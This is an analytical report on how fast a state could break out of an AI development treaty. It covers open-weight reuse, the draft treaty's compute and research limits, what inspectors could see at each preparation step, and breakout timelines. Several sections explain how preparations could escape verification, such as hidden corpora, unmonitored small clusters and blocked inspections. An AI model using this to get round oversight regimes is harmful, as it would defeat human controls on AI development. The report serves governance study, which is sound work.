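The new post-training also depended on large-scale pretraining that DeepSeek had already done. The V4 models were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA. This implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Flash. DeepSeek also continued pretraining after the update. In September it released V4.1-Flash, a new model with 552 billion parameters, and soon began sending all V4-Pro requests to it, according to a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). DeepSeek cited better performance as one reason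 for the switch but did not publish the supporting data.

Existing weights also largely determine a model's size and shape. The model in the example run would have nearly thirty times as many active parameters as V4-Pro. A state could continue pretraining V4-Pro on new text, but the result would still be the smaller model.

Whether a state can skip pretraining in a breakout therefore depends on the capability it wants. For programming, cyberattacks and other work that computers can grade, open weights and good post-training may be enough to match or slightly exceed the best open models. A state would probably still need a large pretraining run to build a model far beyond any existing one, including one that could fully automate AI research, which some agreements aim to prevent.

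## What agreements allow a state to prepare and what inspectors can see

A state can do much of the work described so far before it breaks an agreement, unless the agreement forbids that work. Some proposals limit only chips or training compute. Under such an agreement, a state may build a corpus, run small tests, port its software and write post-training tasks, and inspectors have no grounds to ask about any of this. Other proposals also restrict research that would make AI more capable.

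Finke warns that a limit on training compute would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers can train within the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, restricts research for the same reason.

### The draft's limits on training and chips

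The draft sets two thresholds for training a new model:

| Compute | Rule | Runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Ai2's larger test run for Olmo 3 (6 × 10²⁰) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | SmolLM3 (2 × 10²³), Soofi S (5 × 10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴), LongCat-2.0 (1.0 × 10²⁵) |

The ban on post-training starts at 10²³ FLOP, and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Governments can't take back open weights, but they can try to prevent large changes to them.

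Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must show all its code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's runs. The inspectors also check that the run uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run. It can also exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

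Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. A Machine Intelligence Research Institute post on the thresholds describes the limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the data and algorithms available when the agreement begins. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars. One reader notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law set much higher thresholds, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Another objects that no government could enforce a limit if 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, were enough.

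The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Inspectors there can use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

### The draft's limits on research

The agreement's article on research covers work that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or greatly reduce the computing needed to develop them. It also covers better AI chips and training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. A division of the technical body decides which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments must stop prohibited research and may not fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

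The draft gives no numbers for "significantly" or "dramatically", so the division would have to judge each case. Its definitions list data curation, data generation and ways of splitting training across chips as methods for creating frontier models, so a better text filter could count as restricted research. But running a published filter over new web pages doesn't improve any method, and no article forbids it. Much of a state's preparation applies known methods in this way, so the research limits leave most of it legal.

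| Preparation | Status under the draft | Ordinary use of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Building a corpus | Legal with known methods | Web search, translation |
| Small test runs | Legal and unmonitored up to 10²² FLOP, with known methods | Developing models for single products |
| Porting software | Legal with known methods | Running chatbots on domestic chips |
| Writing tasks and graders | Legal with known methods | Testing AI agents before selling them |
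| Post-training itself | Monitored from 10²² FLOP, banned above 10²³ | Adapting a model to a company's work |

### Visibility of corpus work

A finished corpus is nearly invisible to inspectors because it fits on a few hard drives. Developers download the text and remove duplicates on ordinary processors, which the draft doesn't monitor.

Steps that use AI chips are easier to see. Scoring 100 trillion tokens at Essential AI's rate would take 16 chips well over two years, so a state in a hurry would have to use a declared facility. Generating trillions of tokens of synthetic text also takes a large cluster. In both cases, inspectors would see an existing model being run, which is legal and looks much like serving customers. To learn more, they would need to know what the model is producing and where the output goes.

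*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check research limits, several of which apply to data. Companies could keep records for inspectors, and automatic classifiers could screen what models write. If a treaty limited synthetic data, inspectors could also search training data for text written by AI, but they would do this when reviewing a training run. A state that stored a corpus for a later breakout would have no run to report, so a treaty would need a separate rule to cover stored data.

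### Visibility of small tests

The tests used to choose a data mixture are far below the draft's lower threshold. Ai2's larger test could be finished on 16 H100s in about 30 hours, so it wouldn't need a declared facility.

The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", so a large test program could count as a single run. Five thousand runs like Ai2's would each be legal, but if they were counted as one search, their total of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the ban's limit. The draft does not specify when separate tests become one search.

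A state that can't legally rehearse its large training run at 1 percent of the scale could ask permission to train a model the size of SmolLM3 instead. Inspectors would then see the state's code and data, and often its training problems, so approved practice runs are one of the best sources of information about a state's preparations.

Checking whether small tests involve prohibited research is much harder. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer, and the draft leaves twice that number unmonitored. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so the true requirements, including failures and large-scale checks, were probably higher. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used per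 innovation has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Even so, Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size.

### Visibility of porting

The draft does not mention porting models to domestic chips. Companies already do this to serve customers, and the work produces many of the kernels that a training run needs. An inspector could recognize the kernels used only in training, such as those for the backward pass, but a company training a permitted medical model needs them too.

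It's unclear whether work on faster kernels would count as restricted research. Tuning like the Shenzhen team's greatly reduces the chip-hours a run takes without changing its useful FLOP. The draft would restrict such work only under a broad reading of "computational resources".

The last stage of porting, tuning the full cluster, is where inspectors would learn most. China Telecom's tests on thousands of chips lasted about an hour each. On 4,096 chips with a peak of 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 30 percent utilization, such a test uses

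4,096 × 3.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3,600 seconds = 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is too little compute to require a report, but the cluster has the computing power of roughly 1,600 H100s and must be in a declared facility. Barnett gives the similar example of ZeRO, a standard way of dividing training memory among chips, which took almost no compute to develop but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A limit on FLOP would therefore miss much of this work, so inspectors would have to rely on their access to the facilities.

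Agreements could also make it physically impossible to tune a whole cluster in advance. The draft agreement allows the technical body to restrict the speed of connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and slow external ones. The external connections can carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the gradients of a large training run. A state with such a cluster could still write and test kernels, but it could not tune the whole cluster until it broke the agreement and replaced the connections.

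### Visibility of post-training

Building tasks, graders and sandboxes involves no training, and companies that sell AI agents need them anyway. Sandboxes mostly run on ordinary servers. Inspectors would have little to look at apart from hiring, purchases of expert work and the task collections. They could ask to see the collections, but a large set of programming problems is as useful for testing a product as for a breakout.

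Training on the tasks counts towards the thresholds, but the draft doesn't settle how to count reinforcement learning. The main reinforcement learning phase for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super used at most about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP for learning, just below the monitored threshold. Including the compute used to generate the model's attempts raises that figure to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the threshold. Since generation can take most of the chip time, a treaty should specify whether it counts.

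The ban at 10²³ FLOP also allows a lot of post-training of open-weight models. Including the compute used to generate the tokens, a state could train DeepSeek's V4-Pro on about 255 billion tokens, roughly twice the upper limit for NVIDIA's main phase. It would need American and Chinese approval to train on more than about 25 billion. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks, where post-training can add a lot of capability, might want a lower limit.

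### Checking what people do

Inspectors can learn little from chips about who is writing filters, kernels or graders, or how, so they would have to rely on people and records. Scher and Thiergart focus on locating chips and ruling out large training runs, but they consider whistleblowers and interviews useful for checking almost any claim.

Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track where they now work. They could also place permanent auditors in former AI companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. The institute estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work, which is few enough for officials to track many of them. But preparing a copy of a known model requires more common skills,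 and tens of thousands of people attend AI conferences.

The draft also provides for inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. Each inspection requires the consensus of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This makes the inspections weaker than the short deadline suggests, although a refusal would be informative and both countries would keep their own intelligence services.

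Scher proposes using AI to review code at declared companies and report only possible violations, which would protect commercial secrets. However, proving that the AI saw all the relevant code and that nobody had fooled it is difficult. Experts could also check papers before publication, but restricting publication removes evidence. Even without such a rule, ByteDance's run on Chinese chips stayed secret for over a year.

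Interviews will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project with capable models would need fewer people who might talk. But inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than it would be acceptable to monitor people. Scher is uncertain how well any of this would work.

### Would research limits lengthen a breakout?

The strongest argument for limiting research is that research reduces the compute needed for a training run. The institute cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵). A secret project could then use far fewer chips, and a state with many chips would finish much sooner, shortening Gan's response window.

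Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. The table shows what this would mean for the 110-day example run after a five-year agreement, assuming that progress slows in proportion to effort.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Reduction in compute after five years | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 243 times | 11 hours |
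| 10 percent of the trend | 1.7 times | 64 days |
| 1 percent of the trend | 1.06 times | 104 days |

The first row probably exaggerates the danger of a treaty that limits only compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both help more as training runs grow, so if runs stopped growing, much of the expected progress might stop too. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that about 90 percent of progress depends on scale. If so, a compute limit alone would produce something like the table's second row, and a research ban would add at most about 40 days to this run.

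How much limits on research matter also depends on what the state wants. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute, but finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Research limits would therefore be most effective at preventing small projects from reproducing known capabilities. A state aiming far beyond existing models would still need a very large training run.

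### How much know-how a state would lose

Supporters of research limits also expect expertise to fade during a long pause. Engineers would retire or change jobs, and nobody would have recent experience of a large training run. There seem to be no measurements of how fast this happens.

By the earlier estimates for Chinese chips, an experienced team might need two to four weeks of preparation, and a strong team new to the chips might need three to six months. If a pause left a state with only the second kind of team, preparation would take about two to five months longer, which would substantially delay a breakout if the work is on the critical path.

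A state would probably lose less than this. It can store code, test results and records of past failures. Staff who run chatbots still deal with broken chips and slow networks, and permitted training runs keep the rest of the software in use. The draft's commentary favors giving former AI researchers other work, modeled on a center founded in 1994 that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Such work makes the researchers less likely to join a secret project, but it also keeps them together and in practice. Staff are most likely to lose their skill at finding faults that appear only when thousands of chips train together, because the draft allows no run that would fully exercise it.

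An unwelcome side effect of the ban on designing better chips is that a state's stored kernels should still work after ten years if chip designs stay the same.

If a treaty's limits expire, countries can prepare for the expiry, and Finke notes that extending the treaty to cover those preparations would make it harder to enforce. The draft has no expiry date, but a country can leave if it gives 12 months' notice and exports or disables its large clusters and other key AI equipment. A year is long enough for most of the preparations described here, but a country that obeyed this rule would have no large cluster left for the training run, though the rule would not stop a country from breaking the treaty.

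### Intrusive rules and alternatives

Research limits also have drawbacks unrelated to breakout. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents. The institute recognizes the danger of authoritarian abuse but thinks that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. In the Plan A discussion, one of the scenario's authors objects that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. A critic replies that the limits are meant to slow research, because someone might otherwise publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware.

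Another commenter proposes severely restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, guessing that this might gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would not have to police ideas, but a state could legally keep its corpus, recipe and software up to date while the treaty was in force. Nearly all of the treaty's breakout time would therefore have to come from the shortage of chips.

Plan A relies on openness. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four arrangements, from publishing all AI research to stopping the research altogether, and recommends publication. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR, argues that full transparency would make rules on development almost trivial to check but would also destroy valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. Its author therefore expects a more limited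 system of outside audits.

Openness has opposite effects on breakout time. It would expose new training code and experiments at declared companies, including software beyond what their products need. But it would also give every government a tested training recipe, and according to the transparency plan itself, algorithms would probably leak to secret projects. A state that copied these algorithms could skip months of experiments, though it would still have to adapt the software to its own chips.

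## Which steps lie on the critical path

A real breakout schedule has the same form as the toy schedule at the start. A state can prepare the corpus, port the software and activate the chips at the same time. Full-scale trial runs need all three, pretraining has to wait for the trial runs, and most of post-training has to wait for the base model:

total time = longest of (corpus and recipe, porting, chip activation) + trial runs at full scale + pretraining + post-training on the base model

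Small recipe tests belong with the corpus step because they need text but only a few chips. Chip activation means turning a state's existing chips into one working training cluster, which may involve moving and reconnecting them. How long this takes is a hardware question, so the cases below use an assumed four weeks. For comparison, the Soofi team began its training run less than two months after its computing center opened.

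### Three starting points

Suppose three states each want the example model, which takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each has 100,000 Ascend 910C chips.

The first has engineers who have trained large models on Nvidia chips, but it has no corpus, no training software for Ascend and no post-training tasks. The second has a commercial AI industry that runs chatbots and agents on Ascend and trains small models. It has a corpus and most of the kernels, but it has never trained a large model on these chips. The third has rehearsed every step that doesn't need the whole cluster.

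| Weeks | Cold start | Commercial industry | Rehearsed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and recipe | 4–7 | 2–4 | 0 | Earlier estimates |
| Porting | 10–20 | 2–9 | 0 | Earlier estimates, less the trial runs |
| Chip activation | 4 | 4 | 4 | Assumed |
| Longest of these | 10–20 | 4–9 | 4 | |
| Trial runs at full scale | 3–6 | 2–4 | 1–2 | Assumed |
| Pretraining | 29–54 | 25–36 | 21–25 | Run-time formula, with assumed MFU and running time |
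| Post-training | 4–8 | 4–8 | 4–8 | Earlier estimate |
| Total | 46–88 | 35–57 | 30–39 | |

The pretraining row assumes a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 20 to 30 percent for the cold start, 30 to 34 percent for the commercial industry and 34 percent for the rehearsed state. It also assumes that training progresses 60 to 75 percent of the time in the first two cases and 75 to 90 percent in the third.

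Pretraining is the longest step in every case. Before it can start, the cold-start state has to wait for porting, while the rehearsed state waits only for its chips. The state with a commercial industry waits for its chips if porting goes well, and otherwise for porting.

The corpus is not on the critical path in any of the cases. The cold-start state could spend another 6 to 13 weeks on its corpus and recipe without delaying the run. This would change if the state had no team experienced in large runs. Settling the recipe might then take three to six months, so the corpus and recipe together would take 15 to 29 weeks, longer than porting.

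Post-training takes equally long in all three cases because even the cold-start state can write its tasks and graders during pretraining. It has at least 29 weeks (nearly seven months) for work that should take three to six months. If it left this work until after pretraining, the work would move onto the critical path.

The cold start takes 16 to 49 weeks longer than the rehearsed breakout. Between 8 and 20 of those weeks come before the run, and another 8 to 29 come from running it with worse software.

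A commercial developer would not normally start a run that lasts 54 weeks, because a shorter run on better chips could start later and overtake it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates the longest sensible run from yearly growth in chip performance per dollar (1.37 times), algorithmic efficiency (3 times) and spending on training (3.5 times):

1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months

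If an agreement slowed all three, an evader would gain less by waiting, and the paper assumes that it might train for up to 740 days. A cold-start state could therefore have good reason to begin a run that would be too long to make sense in today's market.

### How real projects compare

No published project matches any of these cases, but several developers have disclosed parts of their timelines.

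*Olmo 3* gives the clearest record of how long these steps take. Ai2 took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of its finished 32-billion-parameter model, using up to 1,024 H100s. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including time lost to crashes and the later training stages on selected data and long texts. Post-training took about nine days. Ai2 then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days and released a better version. These figures exclude work on the training recipe, which Ai2 had done on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

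Ai2 spent part of the nine days finding settings that suited the new base model. It tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning in parallel, which took 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating and merging the results. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to unstable equipment.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from an institute at a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and its post-training took 13.3 days. The institute trained five specialized copies in parallel and merged them in minutes, so reinforcement learning took only 4.7 of those days. Post-training took 14.1 days for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 days for one with 3.7 billion. The smaller models used fewer chips and slightly different methods, but the similar times suggest that post-training is not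 much shorter for small models.

Ai2's nine days and the 21 extra days of reinforcement learning add up to about four weeks. These times exclude the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran tests or waited for chips, so the schedule's four to eight weeks may be only a little pessimistic.

The schedule may allow too little time for the end of pretraining. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in ordinary pretraining, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of selected data and longer texts. If a state added the same proportion of extra tokens, the rehearsed run would take about three weeks longer.

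Trinity Large, from the US company Arcee AI, is the best check on time estimates for a whole project. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Arcee released its first model of its own, with 4.5 billion parameters, in July 2025. In an interview in *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* (Lambert, 2026), Arcee's technology chief describes a six-month sprint that began after that release. According to VentureBeat, Arcee has only 30 people and spent $20 million on the main training run, nearly half of the money it had raised.

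That run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, The Decoder reports. About 21 of the project's 26 weeks therefore went to steps other than pretraining. In the schedule, those steps take 10 to 21 weeks for the state with a commercial industry and 17 to 34 weeks for the cold start. Arcee's time falls where the two ranges overlap, which seems about right for a team that had never trained a large model but used familiar chips. Arcee released a separate reasoning version later, so the six months do not cover all of its post-training.

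### Software counts twice

Software delays the start of a run and also determines how long the run lasts. Cunningham's estimate for LongCat-2.0 was about 33 days at an MFU of 30 percent. The Shenzhen team behind *SLAI T-Rex* made its training 2.93 times as fast by tuning it. If Meituan's software had been slower by that factor, its MFU would have been about 10 percent, and the run would have taken

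33 × 2.93 = 97 days

Suppose a state has software that works but is slow, and tuning it would occupy the whole cluster. If the untuned run takes T days, the state can start now and finish on day T. It can also tune for d days, make the software s times as fast, and finish on day d + T ÷ s. Tuning first is better if

d + T ÷ s < T

which is the same as

d < T × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

For the 97-day run, the limit is 97 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.93), or about 64 days. The example run on 100,000 Ascend 910C chips would take 435 days with the untuned software and 148 with the tuned version, so its limit is 287 days.

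Small improvements justify much less waiting. If more tuning would make a 148-day run 10 percent faster, it is worth delaying the start by at most 13 days. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), by an engineer who worked on the model, reports that upgrading PyTorch reduced the team's training speed by 10 percent. This adds 3.7 days to a run that should take 33 days, so a fix that took a week would not be worth waiting for.

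Most tuning doesn't require this choice, because it doesn't need the full cluster. A state could give 2,000 of its 50,000 chips to its engineers and start the slow run on the other 48,000. If the engineers finished the tuned version after 64 days, the run would be about 64 percent complete. The whole cluster could then use the tuned version to finish the run in 12 days, and the model would be ready after 76 days instead of 97.

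Changing the software during a run is risky, because a mistake could damage a model that was learning well. Engineers would have to check that the new version continued the old one's results, and they could return to a saved copy if it didn't. The rule also applies only to speed, because starting early with software that calculates the wrong gradients saves no time.

Even Nvidia chips do not guarantee high utilization. Sirovatka gives 20 trillion training tokens for Trinity Large, which implies 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 33 days on 2,048 chips, that is about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, roughly 12 percent of a B300's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. This utilization figure includes time lost to failures, and Sirovatka notes that being the first to use a new cluster was unpleasant. By the break-even rule, if more tuning had doubled the training speed, Arcee could have tuned for up to 16 more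 days, finished no later, and used half as much chip time for the run.

### More chips, same preparation

A larger stock of chips shortens pretraining but does little to shorten the other steps. Engineers still have to read test results, write kernels and find faults, and the longest reinforcement learning attempts still take hours.

In the next table, both states have the same software speed (an MFU of 34 percent, with training making progress 75 percent of the time), so only their preparation differs. The steps other than pretraining take 25 weeks from a cold start and 11 weeks for the rehearsed state, roughly the middle of the earlier ranges.

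| Chips | Pretraining (weeks) | Total from a cold start | Total if rehearsed | Reduction from rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 51 | 76 | 62 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 25 | 50 | 36 | 28% |
| 400,000 | 6 | 31 | 17 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 51% |

Rehearsal saves 14 weeks in every row, which is half of the total for a state with a million chips but less than a fifth for one with 50,000. Readiness therefore matters most to the states with the most chips. The table underestimates training time for the largest clusters because it treats training speed as proportional to the number of chips. Communication and failures would make the real gain from adding chips smaller.

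Cunningham gives similar arithmetic for a model like Kimi K3. A 90-day training run would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DT chips, and a 30-day run about 81,000. Tripling the chips would save 60 days, but the other steps would still take 11 weeks, so the whole project would shrink only from 167 days to 107. With a cold start, it would shrink from 265 days to 205.

As the chip stock grows, the speed of the software becomes less important than whether it is correct and keeps running. Software half as fast as in the table adds 25 weeks to the run with 100,000 chips but only two and a half weeks with a million, so a state with the larger stock has little reason to wait for better kernels.

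This affects how long other governments have to respond. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind a halted leader would catch up in 4.4 months (about 19 weeks) instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Adding the steps before pretraining, which Gan leaves out, gives 24 to 25 weeks for a follower that has rehearsed them and 32 to 45 weeks for one that hasn't.

Gan's minimum response window is 6.89 months, or about 30 weeks. The cold-start follower would leave that much time if inspectors could detect its preparations, but the rehearsed one would not. Whatever the true threshold is, the success of an agreement like this could depend on the readiness of a follower with plenty of chips.

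### If the first run fails

The schedule assumes that the first large run succeeds, though not that it goes smoothly. The largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps. A program checked the training loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if the loss stayed too high for ten steps in a row and rose much higher in at least one of them. The software saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, so there was usually a recent one to return to.

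The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 1 percent of the run. Even if every rollback had been as deep as the deepest one in its phase, the team would have repeated only 36 percent of the work, and the real figure was probably far lower. Breakout estimates should account for problems like these in the assumed share of time when training makes progress.

A more serious failure is one that no saved copy can repair, such as a fault that has harmed the model since the first step. The added time is then

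share of the run completed × run length + time to find and fix the fault

If the rehearsed state discovers such a fault halfway through and takes an assumed four weeks to fix it, it loses about 15 to 17 weeks, and its total rises to between 45 and 56 weeks. One failure would therefore eliminate most of its advantage over the state with only a commercial industry.

By the same numbers, two more weeks of trials would shorten the expected total time if they lowered the chance of this failure by more than about 13 percentage points. A team new to its chips could easily achieve that reduction, but a team that had repeatedly trained the same design might not.

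A failed training run delays a state less if it has more chips. With a million chips, a run that stopped halfway would waste little more than a week, and most of the delay would come from finding the fault. Such a state might reasonably skip some trials and treat its first full run as a test.

### If the corpus is out of date

An old corpus would probably not delay even the rehearsed state. Making a usable corpus from current public text takes two or three weeks, and the state has to wait four weeks for its chips. It would still have to check that its recipe worked with the new text, but it could start the training run on the old text and check during the run.

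The largest K2-Horizon model is a good precedent for changing the training data partway through pretraining. Its developers replaced the data mixture after 7 trillion of 15.1 trillion tokens, raising the share of web text and replacing some source code with worked reasoning about code. They kept the model's parameters but discarded the optimizer's stored averages, then raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps, only 0.2 percent of the run. If the state changed the mixture at the same point in the rehearsed schedule, it would have 10 to 12 weeks from the start of pretraining to prepare newer text.

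### If AI agents do the engineering

AI agents could shorten a cold start by doing much of the porting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

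Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run and serve models. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on this kind of code, and porting involves similar work on kernels and memory.

A success rate of 25 percent can still be useful if a program can check the result. If each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, the chance that at least one of eight works is

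1 − 0.75⁸ = 90 percent

An agent may repeat the same mistake, so the real chance is lower. Without an automatic check, the state would have eight versions and someone would have to find the good one.

OpenAI's researchers may also have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise since March does not measure capability alone. In a second estimate, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR considered AI assistance the likely cause of most of this acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful.

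Neither source measures how fast agents port software, but a twofold speedup is a reasonable assumption for testing the schedule. That would cut the cold-start state's porting time from 10–20 weeks to 5–10. If the agents also improved its software to the level of the state with a commercial industry, pretraining would take 25–36 weeks instead of 29–54. Together, these changes would reduce the total from 46–88 weeks to 37–60, close to the other state's 35–57. Chen and colleagues showed that such gains in speed are possible on eight chips, but not on a large cluster.

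If agents could port the software instantly, porting would no longer be on the critical path, and the cold-start state would save 6 to 13 weeks. It would still need 4 to 7 weeks for its corpus and recipe. Most of the remaining time would be pretraining, which agents can shorten only by making the software faster or the run more reliable.

Agents could help most with reliability by monitoring the run. If a run had 40 problems, as many as K2-Horizon had rollbacks, and agents handled 79 percent of them correctly, people would still have to deal with about eight, probably including some of the hardest to diagnose. OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. A state new to its chips would have few experts who could supply that judgment.
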